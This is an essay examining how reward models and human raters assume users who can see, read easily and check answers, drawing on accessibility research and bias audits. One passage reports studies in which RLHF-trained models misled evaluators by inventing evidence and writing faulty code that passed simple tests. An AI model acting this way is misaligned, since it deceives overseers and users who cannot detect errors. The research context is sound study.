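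Screen readers also speak some of the formatting. They usually read out an emoji's name, so a listener might hear a green tick as "check mark button". If answer A used a tick in each of 12 cells, the ticks would add only about 12 characters to its length, but a listener would hear 36 extra words, which take about 14 seconds at 150 words a minute. Bold type may not change the speech, but if the app fails to convert the markdown, the listener may hear the asterisks.

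Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people about online forums and AI tools. On forums, screen reader announcements such as "heading level 2" and "link" could make the discussion harder to follow, and screen readers sometimes read out every space and slash in a piece of code. Yet all the participants wanted headings, because a keyboard shortcut lets them jump from one heading to the next to find a particular part.

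Some participants also complained that AI tools gave long answers even when they had asked for short, step-by-step instructions. When the steps were in the middle of a long explanation, one said, "I can't just skim, so I listen, rewind, listen again." Others had asked for separate steps and received a paragraph that ran several actions together. A reward model that favoured plain paragraphs would therefore not suit these users either. Numbered lists are useful to them, although the corrections described above treat list formatting as superficial.

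Consistent structure also matters. *LLM impact on BLV programming* (2025) shows that several coding tools structure their answers to the same prompt differently, which makes it hard for blind and low-vision programmers to know where to look. Raters who compare two answers at a time are unlikely to notice this, because either structure may seem fine by itself.

The app can solve part of the problem. The chat interface in *Touching or Chatting* (2026), which the team tested with a blind co-author, marks every message as a heading so users can jump between messages, announces who wrote each one, and reads new answers aloud as they arrive. The labels are hidden from view, so a sighted rater viewing the same conversation wouldn't know whether they were there.

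### Reading level

Short answers can still be hard to read. A reward model that has learned to score 120-word answers above 350-word ones may give high scores to dense sentences full of unfamiliar terms, which would be little help to someone with limited literacy.

The usual formulas for reading level are only rough guides. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared automatic measures with people's judgements in five datasets. The Flesch-Kincaid reading-ease score, based on word and sentence length, had correlations with those judgements that ranged in strength from 0.32 to 0.58. For a trained scorer labelled "readability", the correlation was never above 0.17. Model judges relied more on specialist terms and sentence structure, which seem closer to what makes a text hard, but they cost more to run.

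People who listen to text may need shorter sentences. Editing Research's *editing sentence length for screen reader user accessibility* (2021) describes an experiment by Kadayat and Eika in which people using a screen reader best understood sentences of fewer than 20 words and found them the least work. All the participants were sighted, so the result may not apply to people who listen to a screen reader every day.

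A developer can also tell the judge who the reader is. *MedReadCtrl* (2025), which covers medical text, asks a model judge for separate preferences at US school grades 2, 5, 8 and 11. A single score would not show whether a system wins at grade 11 but loses at grade 2, which could happen. For the phone plans, such a judge might prefer "data allowance" for one reader and "how much internet you get each month" for another.

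The judgements still depend on who makes them. An earlier project, *ReadCtrl* (2024), used five human annotators to judge text written for different reading levels. All were fluent in English and had at least a bachelor's degree from an American university. They could probably tell which of two texts was simpler, but they were proxy raters for anyone who reads at a second-grade level, and might not notice which words would be too hard for that person.

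### When a longer answer helps

In the 2022 Wikipedia study, blind and low-vision people tended to rate longer image descriptions higher, but the blind people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed complained about long-winded AI answers. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Each accurate detail in an image description gives someone who can't see the picture information they may have no other way to get, whereas background information delays the next step for someone trying to change a setting. The image descriptions were also far shorter than a typical long-winded AI answer.

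The same person may want descriptions of different lengths in different situations. In *SceneScout* (2025), blind participants used an AI tool to explore street-level images. They preferred short and medium descriptions when previewing a route, and medium and long ones when exploring an area. One participant wanted short descriptions in familiar places and more detail in unfamiliar ones. All participants valued being able to switch between lengths.

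People also differ in how much detail they want. *WanderGuide* (2025), a study of a robot guide for blind people, found three groups with different preferences for detail, including "destination-oriented" users. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), one participant found the model-written directions wordy or condescending. Participants also wanted more precise instructions in a kitchen than in an open outdoor space, so a few extra words may be worth hearing where there are more obstacles.

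Urgency also affects which answer is better for the user. *Audo-Sight* (2026) describes an assistant for blind and low-vision users that skips the final polishing of its answers when a request is urgent. The assistant scored higher overall than the smaller models in the comparison but lower for clarity. A judge who didn't know that the user was about to cross a road might reasonably prefer the more polished answer, even if it arrived too late to help.

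Even a carefully chosen fixed length target would therefore serve blind users badly. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* rates sufficiency and conciseness separately, which helps show whether a short answer is efficient or leaves something out. But the judge still needs to know what the user is doing to decide how much information is enough.

Often the assistant won't know either, and then the order of the answer matters more than its total length. Answer C's opening sentence names the cheapest plan. If that sentence has 15 words, a listener at 150 words a minute has heard the main point after six seconds. Sighted raters should notice it too, since people pay most attention to the start of an answer. An assistant could even give only that sentence and offer to compare the plans in detail. A rater might mark such a reply down as thin, unless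 the guidelines, like those for HelpSteer3, allow raters to assume that the conversation will continue.

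## Checking: answers that are safe only if the user can verify them

Answer A advises the reader to check current prices before signing up for a phone plan. A reader who does will probably catch a wrong price, but one who can't may end up with a two-year contract for the wrong plan. The value of an answer therefore depends partly on how likely its reader is to notice a mistake.

### One pair of answers, two readers

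A short formula makes this explicit:

expected value = (1 − p)V − p(1 − d)L − c

Here p is the chance that the answer contains a serious error, and d is the chance that the reader detects it. V is the answer's value if it is right, L is the loss from acting on an undetected error, and c is the effort of checking. A detected error counts as zero because it does no damage but leaves the reader without an answer.

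Suppose a user who signs up for the wrong plan loses 60 points. Answer A is worth 10 points if it is right, but it makes so many claims that it has a 10 per cent chance of a serious error. Answer B is worth 7 points and has a 2 per cent chance of a serious error.

| Reader | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% of errors; checking costs 0.5 points | 7.90 | 6.24 |
| Detects 10% of errors; spends nothing on checking | 3.60 | 5.78 |

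For the second reader, A's value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 60, or 3.6. The first reader does better with A and the second with B. If the first reader is a rater, her honest preference for A will train the assistant to give the second reader the worse answer.

When both answers take the same effort to check, A is better for users who detect more than about 55 per cent of errors. But if the loss is below about 30 points, A is better even for someone who detects only one error in ten, so a wrong assumption about checking does little harm on trivial questions.

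Some people detect few errors because checking takes them too much time or effort. Suppose the second reader could also detect 90 per cent of errors, but uses a screen reader and takes ten times as long, as some research has found screen reader users do on web tasks. Checking would subtract 5 points. A would then be worth 3.4 points if he checked it and 3.6 if he didn't, so he would be right to skip the check, and B would still be the better answer for him.

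### How blind people check what AI tells them

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people, one of whom had low vision, about phone apps that read print aloud and describe photographs. Beforehand, the researchers asked participants for examples of output they trusted, output they doubted and output they felt unsure about.

Participants learned an app's weaknesses mainly by trying it where they already knew the answer. One used an app in a familiar bar and heard it list brands the bar didn't sell. Others relied on touch or sound. When an app described a package as a possible ice pop, one participant could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another asked an app to read the extension number on their office phone, then called it and reached the school counsellor.

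These methods need something to touch, hear or call. One participant compared apps' descriptions of a photographed room. The descriptions conflicted, which revealed a problem but not whether one object was a clock or a hat. Another participant couldn't check the buttons on a grill with a second app because that app was designed to read text and the buttons had symbols.

Detection also depends on how plausible the error sounds. A web address ending in "dot corn" is obviously wrong. But when an app read the date "10/01" on a work document as October 1st, nothing in the sentence suggested that the date meant 10 January. AI has improved greatly since these interviews in 2023, and absurd mistakes have probably declined faster than plausible ones. If so, p has fallen, but the remaining errors are harder to detect.

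Written instructions cause similar trouble. The blind people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed had received AI advice that mentioned nonexistent menus and buttons. A sighted user can often see that a button is missing, but these participants had to check the interface item by item. One received iPhone steps mixed into instructions for JAWS, a Windows screen reader, and searched the menus repeatedly because he thought he had missed something.

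Testing advice can be dangerous. One participant refused to reset his software as suggested because doing so might erase the settings he relied on to use the computer. For him, checking the advice meant risking his access as well as spending time.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision screen-reader users about asking AI for help they might once have sought from another person. Participants found errors most easily when they already knew the subject. One noticed a mistake in a measurement through their own expertise, not because the tool expressed any doubt. People therefore tend to have the most trouble checking the answers they need most, because those answers concern subjects they don't know well.

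Participants preferred to ask a person financial, medical and navigation questions. Dey and colleagues point out that this assumes users can tell in advance which questions will matter. For example, a user may not realize that a question about phone plans matters until the first bill arrives.

The same person can find one answer easy to check and another impossible. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. One pasted about a thousand lines of code into ChatGPT, which reported missing parentheses on line 998. He added them and the program worked, so he had confirmed the answer with almost no effort. A description of a diagram can't be tested by running it. For some visual material, participants had to ask sighted colleagues, although many had turned to AI to avoid doing that.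 One said that without another person, "there's absolutely no way for me to know if it is hallucinating".

Interviews can show how people check, but not how often they succeed. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested 15 blind and low-vision people on nine images chosen because they are difficult for AI models. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, including errors, guesses and opinions. When they had only one description, they flagged an average of 0.53 claims. Across these 45 trials, they correctly identified just seven false statements.

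Lack of detail was the most common reason for distrusting a single description, accounting for 13 of the 24 flagged claims. If users treat detail as a sign of reliability, they may trust a long answer with a wrong price more than a short answer with the right one.

The study doesn't report how many errors participants missed, so it doesn't give a value for d. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people found only about half of the errors made by object-recognition tools. That is close to the 55 per cent threshold in the phone-plan example, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

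A reader who can't check an answer has a problem even when it is right. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications and found 175 instances of harm. They list being unable to verify output as one of three patterns of harm specific to disability. They class it as a quality-of-service failure in their introduction but as an interpersonal harm in their results, because it makes people dependent on the system. The expected-value formula leaves out this dependence because it gives a correct answer the same value for everyone.

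The review also warns that explanations can be as hard to check as the output. For instance, a tool might justify its description of a photograph by highlighting part of the image, which is useless to someone who can't see it.

### Do raters catch the errors?

Raters often don't read an entire answer, let alone check it. A sighted rater with a web browser could check many of the claims in an answer. If raters did this thoroughly, their choices would at least favour accurate answers, even if they gave too little weight to errors that other people would miss.

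In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 AI and reference texts, while another group scored the same texts for overall quality. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and changes to information in the request had much smaller effects.

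These figures rely on crowdworkers to find the errors, so the team ran a second experiment to test how well they did this. The team instructed models to sound either confident or cautious, without telling the crowdworkers, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

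Ratings of confidence and quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that confident wording raises the score. The crowdworkers' mistakes about factual errors are better evidence, because the researchers controlled the tone. The models are very old, but there is little reason to think people have become less susceptible to a confident tone.

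In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on judgements like these. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take an average reader 16 minutes. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run it with their own tests.

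Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of the models' wrong answers afterwards. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent when training used a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent when it used one based on votes from a public chatbot site. On the programming task, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models sometimes invented evidence to support a wrong answer, or wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use.

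In the formula, the share of wrong answers people approve is 1 − d, so the first increase would mean that d fell from 0.59 to 0.35. With the invented phone-plan figures, that drop is enough to make B better than A.

The size of the effect is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people.

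The approval rates from before training are probably more reliable, because those answers came from models that hadn't gone through the disputed step. Even before that step, experienced readers working under a time limit approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers in the comparison, although they earned twice as much for a correct judgement.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how such mistakes happen. Evaluators often skimmed an answer or matched keywords instead of analysing it. They had trouble noticing contradictions, and when the text was fluent, they tended to fill in its gaps themselves.

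Raters who miss errors are poor stand-ins for users who miss them, because the user bears the consequences of a mistake and the rater doesn't. In the phone-plan example, a rater who never notices an error and never signs the contract compares only how good the two answers look, giving A 10 points and B 7. A's lead is then 3 points, compared with 1.66 from the rater who checks carefully. Both raters favor A, although it is worth 2.18 points less than B to the user.

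### Lower scores for expressing doubt

Answer B includes a warning about which price is uncertain. The warning is most useful to someone who wouldn't find the problem alone. A rater who has just confirmed the price on the company's website has little use for it and may see it as clutter.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how reward models and human raters respond to expressions of certainty and doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of certainty an average of 0.82. In the human preference data, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Raters chose texts with expressions of doubt 9 per cent less often than plain texts. They showed no preference for added certainty, so an assistant trained on their choices would learn mainly to leave out its doubts.

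Newer reward models still penalise doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that then led a major benchmark. They took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". A reasonable scoring system would rank the possible answers in this order:

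right and direct ≥ right but unsure ≥ wrong but unsure ≥ wrong and direct

All five models tended to score a direct wrong answer above an unsure wrong one, which reverses the last part of this order. When the right answer expressed doubt, their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

If the penalty for including a warning is one point and β is 0.5, training cuts the odds that the assistant gives the answer with the warning to about one-seventh of what they were.

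Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without retraining the models. They removed the direction in a model's internal representations that separates unsure answers from direct ones, much as Liu, Miao and colleagues did for length. Afterwards, models that ranked the right answer first still favoured direct wording, but those that ranked the wrong answer first favoured unsure wording. This pattern is close to what a user who can't check the answers would want.

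The test put a general statement of doubt at the start of a short answer. Raters and reward models might score a warning about a specific price higher, since it gives the reader something to act on, but neither study tested this.

### Warnings and citations

Developers could reply that an assistant needs only to say what it is unsure about and link to its sources. Many blind users would welcome being told when an assistant is unsure. One person Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed said of AI tools, "If it doesn't know, it should just say so."

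The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about confidence ratings. One thought a percentage would help users decide quickly whether to find someone to read a document to them. Another cared only whether the app worked. A third doubted that an app could measure its own accuracy without the original document to compare against. One participant wanted to know where in the document the doubtful text was, which a single percentage can't show.

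A warning is most useful when it applies to a particular claim and leaves the reader with a safe choice. A reader who is told that the cheapest plan's price is uncertain can choose the next cheapest or phone the company. Adding "Check current prices" to every answer doesn't distinguish the 10 per cent that are wrong from the 90 per cent that are right. It doesn't help a reader who can't check, although it may make the answer look responsible to a rater.

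Disagreement between models can provide more specific warnings. Chen and colleagues also gave participants summaries of where nine descriptions from three AI models agreed and disagreed. With these summaries, participants flagged an average of 2.62 unreliable claims per image, compared with 0.53 for single descriptions, and correctly identified 63 false statements instead of seven. False alarms rose from five to 13. Part of the improvement must come from there being more errors to find in nine descriptions than in one. Still, participants rated the summaries' content less reliable than single descriptions (3.93 out of 7 compared with 5.78), and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing variations, evidently accepting some extra listening time to learn where the models disagreed.

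However, agreement among the three models doesn't prove that they are right. If all three misread a blurred price in the same way, the wrong price will appear in the summary as a point of agreement.

Citations help only if they make checking easy enough. The screen-reader user in the phone-plan example would lose 5 points to the effort of checking answer A. That loss would have to fall below about 2.6 points for a checked A to be worth more to him than an unchecked B. A link straight to the right price might reduce it enough, and he would gain far more from the link than the sighted reader, who loses only half a point to checking.

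Providing many links would not ensure that blind users can verify an answer. Kodandaram and colleagues cite research in which blind people typically visited about four links per search and sighted people about 13. On forums, half of the people they interviewed had trouble with links labelled only "here" or "more", and participants often avoided such links for fear of losing their place. Once a page opens, the information they need, such as a price, may be in a badly coded table or an image with no description.

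AI tools had also given some participants made-up references with believable titles, version numbers and web addresses. Participants opened the links and compared sources before concluding that the references were false. Bad citations therefore waste the most time for people who check them, and they may lead people who don't check to trust the answer more. Raters may even reward bad citations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they preferred replies with dead links.

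Some improvements are easy to make. Participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study wanted link labels that gave the name of the resource and its address. An assistant could also quote the line that contains the price, along with its date, so the user hears the evidence without leaving the conversation, though the user would still have to trust that the quotation was genuine. It could also give the company's phone number, so that someone who finds the website difficult could call to check.

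Rewarding accuracy first would reduce the need to check. In the phone-plan example, lowering A's error rate by one percentage point is worth 0.16 points to the reader who detects 90 per cent of errors and 0.64 points to the reader who detects 10 per cent. A developer who measures the benefit only with capable checkers would therefore underestimate it fourfold for the second reader.

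## Testing a reward model for the user it assumes

A developer can test a reward model for assumptions about users' abilities by comparing its scores for two versions of the same answer. Suppose one version of the phone-plan answer tells the user to pick the plan in the green cell, and the other names the plan. If the green-cell version scores higher even when the user has mentioned a screen reader, the model is rewarding a color cue that this user may not be able to perceive.

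Researchers have run tests like this for dialect, gender, race and opinions. No one seems to have published a similar audit of a general text reward model for users' sight, reading or ability to check an answer, but researchers have tried most of the parts such an audit would need.

### Changing the wording but not the content

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It used the 1,843 examples left after removing programming questions from RewardBench, a standard test that gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Software rewrote every prompt and answer in the dialect, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

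The better answer was still better after the rewriting, so a model that ignored dialect would have picked it just as often. Instead, all 17 models became less accurate, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the PIN question, one model correctly favoured a refusal in mainstream English but favoured an answer that gave out the PIN in the rewritten version.

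The team also kept the prompt in African American Language and scored the same answer in both dialects. All 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher score, so training with them would push an assistant away from the user's dialect. Some users may not mind. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

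The rewriting itself may cause part of the effect. Reviewers gave one of the rewriting tools only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, scored without a prompt, six models tended to score mainstream English higher, nine tended to score African American Language higher, and two showed no clear preference. An edited answer about phone plans could likewise lose points just because it reads oddly.

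In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short sentences such as "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise unchanged answers. In their main example, they trained a reward model on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, then had it compare each answer with a copy that began with the added sentence. The model chose the copy with "I am a woman." 98.8 per cent of the time, whereas a model unaffected by the sentence would choose it half the time.

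They also tested whether the sentence could override a difference in quality. The model normally picked the better of two answers 79 per cent of the time. When the worse answer began with "I am a woman." and the better one had no extra sentence, that fell to 61 per cent.

The pretrained models that Kumar and colleagues compared started with different preferences among these sentences but had similar ones after training on the Reddit data. When the models were trained on Anthropic's 2022 data instead, copies with no extra sentence tended to win. The preference data seem to have mattered more than the starting model here, whereas Christian and colleagues found that pretraining had a lasting effect in their tests of single words.

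Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by making three copies of each training pair, adding random sentences to the answers and keeping the original label. This assumes that the added sentence never changes which answer is better, which is mostly sensible when the sentence mentions a person's race or gender. It would be wrong for "I use a screen reader", because the model would learn to ignore the remark that explains why a table might not work.

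This experiment placed the sentences before the answer, where they seem to describe the answer's writer. A test of how the reward model treats a user's ability has to put the statement about ability in the prompt, so that it describes the user.

### Comparing scores with people's choices

These tests show that a feature affects the score, but not whether the people concerned would agree with the result. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models with the choices of people in PRISM, the dataset that links preferences to a survey of each participant. A group's agreement rate is the share of answer pairs that the model and the person rank in the same order:

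agreement rate = pairs ranked in the same order / all pairs judged by the group

They then subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest. Across the nine models, this gap ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender and from 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. The study covers nine attributes but not disability. Of these, English proficiency is the closest to reading ability. Its gaps ranged from 4.2 to 11.1 points, and the differences between groups were statistically significant in only four of the nine models.

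A large gap can also arise by chance, especially if one group is small. One model had a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups, but the p-value was 0.22, so differences like these would not be surprising even if the model treated the groups alike. The agreement rate also doesn't show what people disagreed with the model about, which could be an answer's length, its politics or anything else.

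Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used survey questions, which make it clear what a reward model and a group of people disagree about. The model scored every possible reply to a question, and Elle converted the scores to percentages by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Elle compared these percentages with the replies of 60 groups of Americans.

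The match between the percentages and people's replies depended mainly on which of the seven reward models Elle used. The order of the groups was more consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The order is probably the more reliable result, because the percentages depend on each model's scale. Multiplying scores of 2, 1 and 0 by ten would not change the ranking of the replies, but it would give the top one nearly 100 per cent.

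Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a person in the prompt. One version was a short biography, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave a survey question about the person and its answer. The effects were small, with effect sizes between 0.064 and 0.148, and most models matched the group better without any description.

This suggests that mentioning a screen reader may not be enough. But the reward models were mostly from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of a description of the user. Predicting someone's political opinions from their age is also harder than working out that a blind person won't see a green cell.

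Another of Elle's experiments is the closest to an audit involving disability. It used questions designed to reveal stereotypes, and the reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. The experiment tested for prejudice in what an answer says about disabled people, but didn't test whether the answer is useful to them.

### Averages that hide opposite biases

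Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and studied five in detail. In one experiment, a model chose between a stereotyped sentence and one that contradicted the stereotype. A popular model called Skywork-8B chose the stereotyped sentence about 51 per cent of the time, which looks neutral. Their results by topic work out as follows:

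| Stereotypes about | How often Skywork-8B chose the stereotyped sentence |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Occupation | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |
| All topics together | 51% |

An average could hide a reward model's assumptions about users' abilities. The model might score answers higher for using tables, which suits people who can see them, and also for opening with the main point, which suits people who listen. Suppose the tester marked each pair of answers plus when the model's choice suited the first group and minus when it suited the second. The marks could cancel out when added up, and the model would appear to make no assumption about the user.

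Two tests of what seems to be the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", yet it was the most likely of the five models to choose gender stereotypes. The five models also changed between 9 and 32 per cent of their choices in the pronoun test when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text. A test that used only one table and one question about phone plans would therefore prove very little.

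In a useful control, the model chose between a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context and an irrelevant one. InternLM2-7B, the model that seemed best at avoiding stereotypes, chose the irrelevant sentence 56 per cent of the time. With the explicit instruction, this fell to about 13 per cent. A test of assumptions about users' abilities should have a similar control. For example, when the user mentions a screen reader, an accurate table should still score higher than a short, plain answer that names the wrong plan.

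### Finding features without guessing them first

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right feature. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find features directly from the preference data.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a few active features, then learns 32 ways the answers tend to differ, about four of which are active for any given pair. A language model describes each feature in words after looking at examples, and another model checks the description on pairs that weren't used to write it. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

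Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. In votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, markdown formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2022 data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers had an 8-point advantage. These preferences are relevant to whether users can see an answer's formatting and check its claims, and the method found them without anyone specifying either ability in advance.

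The features account for about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss some of what raters care about. They are also only associated with raters' votes. Raters may have voted for formatted answers because they were better organised, and might have liked the same organisation in plain paragraphs.

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so before paying anyone to judge, a developer can check whether the answers differ enough in layout for a reward model to learn from them. But the method uses only the answers, not the prompts, so it can show that raters liked markdown in general but not whether they still liked it when the user mentioned a screen reader. To find that out, a developer would have to collect enough such prompts and analyse them separately.

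Two related methods could supply more ideas for test pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how to compress a set of choices into written principles. If one principle were "choose the answer with more visual structure", a blind reader could immediately object. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post, searches a seven-billion-parameter reward model for features that raise or lower its scores. This could find tendencies the model did not learn from the raters.

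### Building pairs about ability

Researchers have several tests for personalised reward models, but these cover differences between users other than ability. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common ones. In two, users differ in which qualities of a response they value, and in the third, combinations of existing reward models simulate the users.

*Personalized RewardBench* is a better guide because Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to make both answers good. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met a particular user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the user's criteria, the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5. On general quality, both kinds averaged at least 4.3, but they didn't match perfectly. On questions about society and culture, for instance, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for one kind and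 4.30 for the other.

The best reward model picked the right answer at most 75.94 per cent of the time in any subject. It had no information about the user, and Ma and colleagues think it beat chance partly because personal criteria overlap with general ideas of a good answer. Adding a user's history to the input made standard reward models less accurate, since they had never trained on such input. A test of ability should therefore use a short remark of the kind people make in conversation.

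Pairs about ability should be easier to match, because the tester can edit one feature of a finished answer instead of generating two. Four kinds of pair would cover seeing, reading and checking:

| Feature | Version that relies on the ability | Version that relies on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A table of three plans | The same facts in three sentences |
| Reference | "Choose the plan in the green cell" | "Choose the Saver plan" |
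| Order | Names the cheapest plan in the last sentence | Names it in the first sentence |
| Checking | "Verify this price before you sign up" | Quotes the line with the price, its date and the company's phone number |

Each kind needs many questions, not only ones about phone plans. The tester should finish the answers before adding any statement about the user, because answers that a model writes after reading "I use a screen reader" might differ in accuracy as well as layout. *AccessEval* (2025) tested 11 language models on queries related to nine types of disability, and seven of the models had their lowest factual accuracy on queries about vision.

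The entries in the right-hand column won't be right for every user. One blind person told Kodandaram and colleagues, "Lists are really helpful because I can jump between them". Another might like a well-coded table for the same reason, so a tester who assumed that plain sentences were always better could wrongly fail a reward model that preferred a list or table. Eight of the 14 people in that study also wanted advice that fitted their screen reader and browser. One complained of shortcuts that didn't exist in JAWS, the screen reader he used. A fifth kind of pair could compare a shortcut that works in the user's software with one that doesn't.

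### Why only differences within a prompt count

The next step is to score each pair under several prompts. One prompt contains only the question. Others add a sentence about the user, such as "I use a screen reader" or "I use a large monitor". A control prompt adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "I use a fountain pen", to show how much the scores change just because five words were added.

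An answer's scores before and after the added sentence may not be comparable. As Zhao proved, Bradley-Terry scores can include any amount, c(x), that depends only on the prompt x, without changing the predicted choices. Adding a sentence to the prompt may change c(x).

Suppose a reward model scores a table 4.0 and plain sentences 3.0, and these scores fall to 2.5 and 1.0 when the user adds "I use a screen reader". The table's lead has grown from 1.0 to 1.5, so the statement has made the model favour the table more. Someone who looked only at the table's score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned that tables are worse for this user.

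In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored one answer to each of 127 questions, both without a user description and with each of six descriptions. When the description was of a distressed, vulnerable person, ArmoRM-8B gave higher scores than it did without a description (effect size 0.76), while Skywork-8B gave lower ones (−1.12). They conclude that training with ArmoRM would teach an assistant to prioritise vulnerable users, and training with Skywork would do the opposite.

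The scores don't show whether either model would make an assistant more supportive. The team scored only one answer per question, so the whole shift could be a change in c(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. In the usual training objective, such a change multiplies the weight of every possible answer to that prompt by the same factor. That factor cancels when the weights are converted to probabilities, so the best solution for the assistant stays the same. To test for an effect on supportiveness, the team would have needed to score a supportive answer and an unsupportive one under the same description.

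Harry and colleagues also argue that a good reward model should give an answer the same score no matter who asks. That principle would prevent the model from preferring different answers for users with different abilities, which blind users need it to do.

The number to record is the lead under each prompt:

lead(x) = r(x, version that relies on the ability) − r(x, other version)

Because c(x) cancels within each lead, a tester can compare one model's leads across prompts. Under Bradley-Terry, a change in the lead is a change in the model's log-odds that one version beats the other. Leads from different models are harder to compare because their scales can differ enormously. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, the average size of the gap between two versions was 0.002 points for one model and 27 for another. When testing several models, comparing which version scores higher is safer.

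### A worked example

The table shows invented leads for one question. A positive number means that the version relying on the ability scores higher.

| Pair | No statement | "I use a fountain pen" | "I use a large monitor" | "I use a screen reader" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table or sentences | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Green cell or plan's name | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Cheapest plan last or first | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
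| "Verify this" or check supplied | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The assumed user is the one whose description gives results closest to those from a prompt that says nothing about the user. When the prompt mentions a large monitor, all four pairs keep the same winner as with no statement, and the leads differ by an average of 0.08. When it mentions a screen reader, one pair reverses and the average difference is 0.48. This model therefore seems to assume someone who can see a large screen. Mentioning a fountain pen, which is irrelevant, also changed the leads by an average of 0.08, so the monitor had no more effect than an irrelevant remark.

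When the user mentions a screen reader, the green-cell pair reverses, as it should, but the table's lead over the sentences only shrinks from 1.2 to 0.9. If β is 0.5, training with a lead of 0.9 still multiplies the odds of the table against the sentences by about six for this user. Whether that is a mistake depends on which version screen-reader users choose when they try both in the actual app.

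The last row doesn't change, and it doesn't necessarily need to, because someone who uses a screen reader may still be able to check a price. To test that pair, the tester needs a user statement such as "I can't look anything up right now". If "Verify this" still led by 0.5 points, the model would be rewarding advice that the user had just said they couldn't follow.

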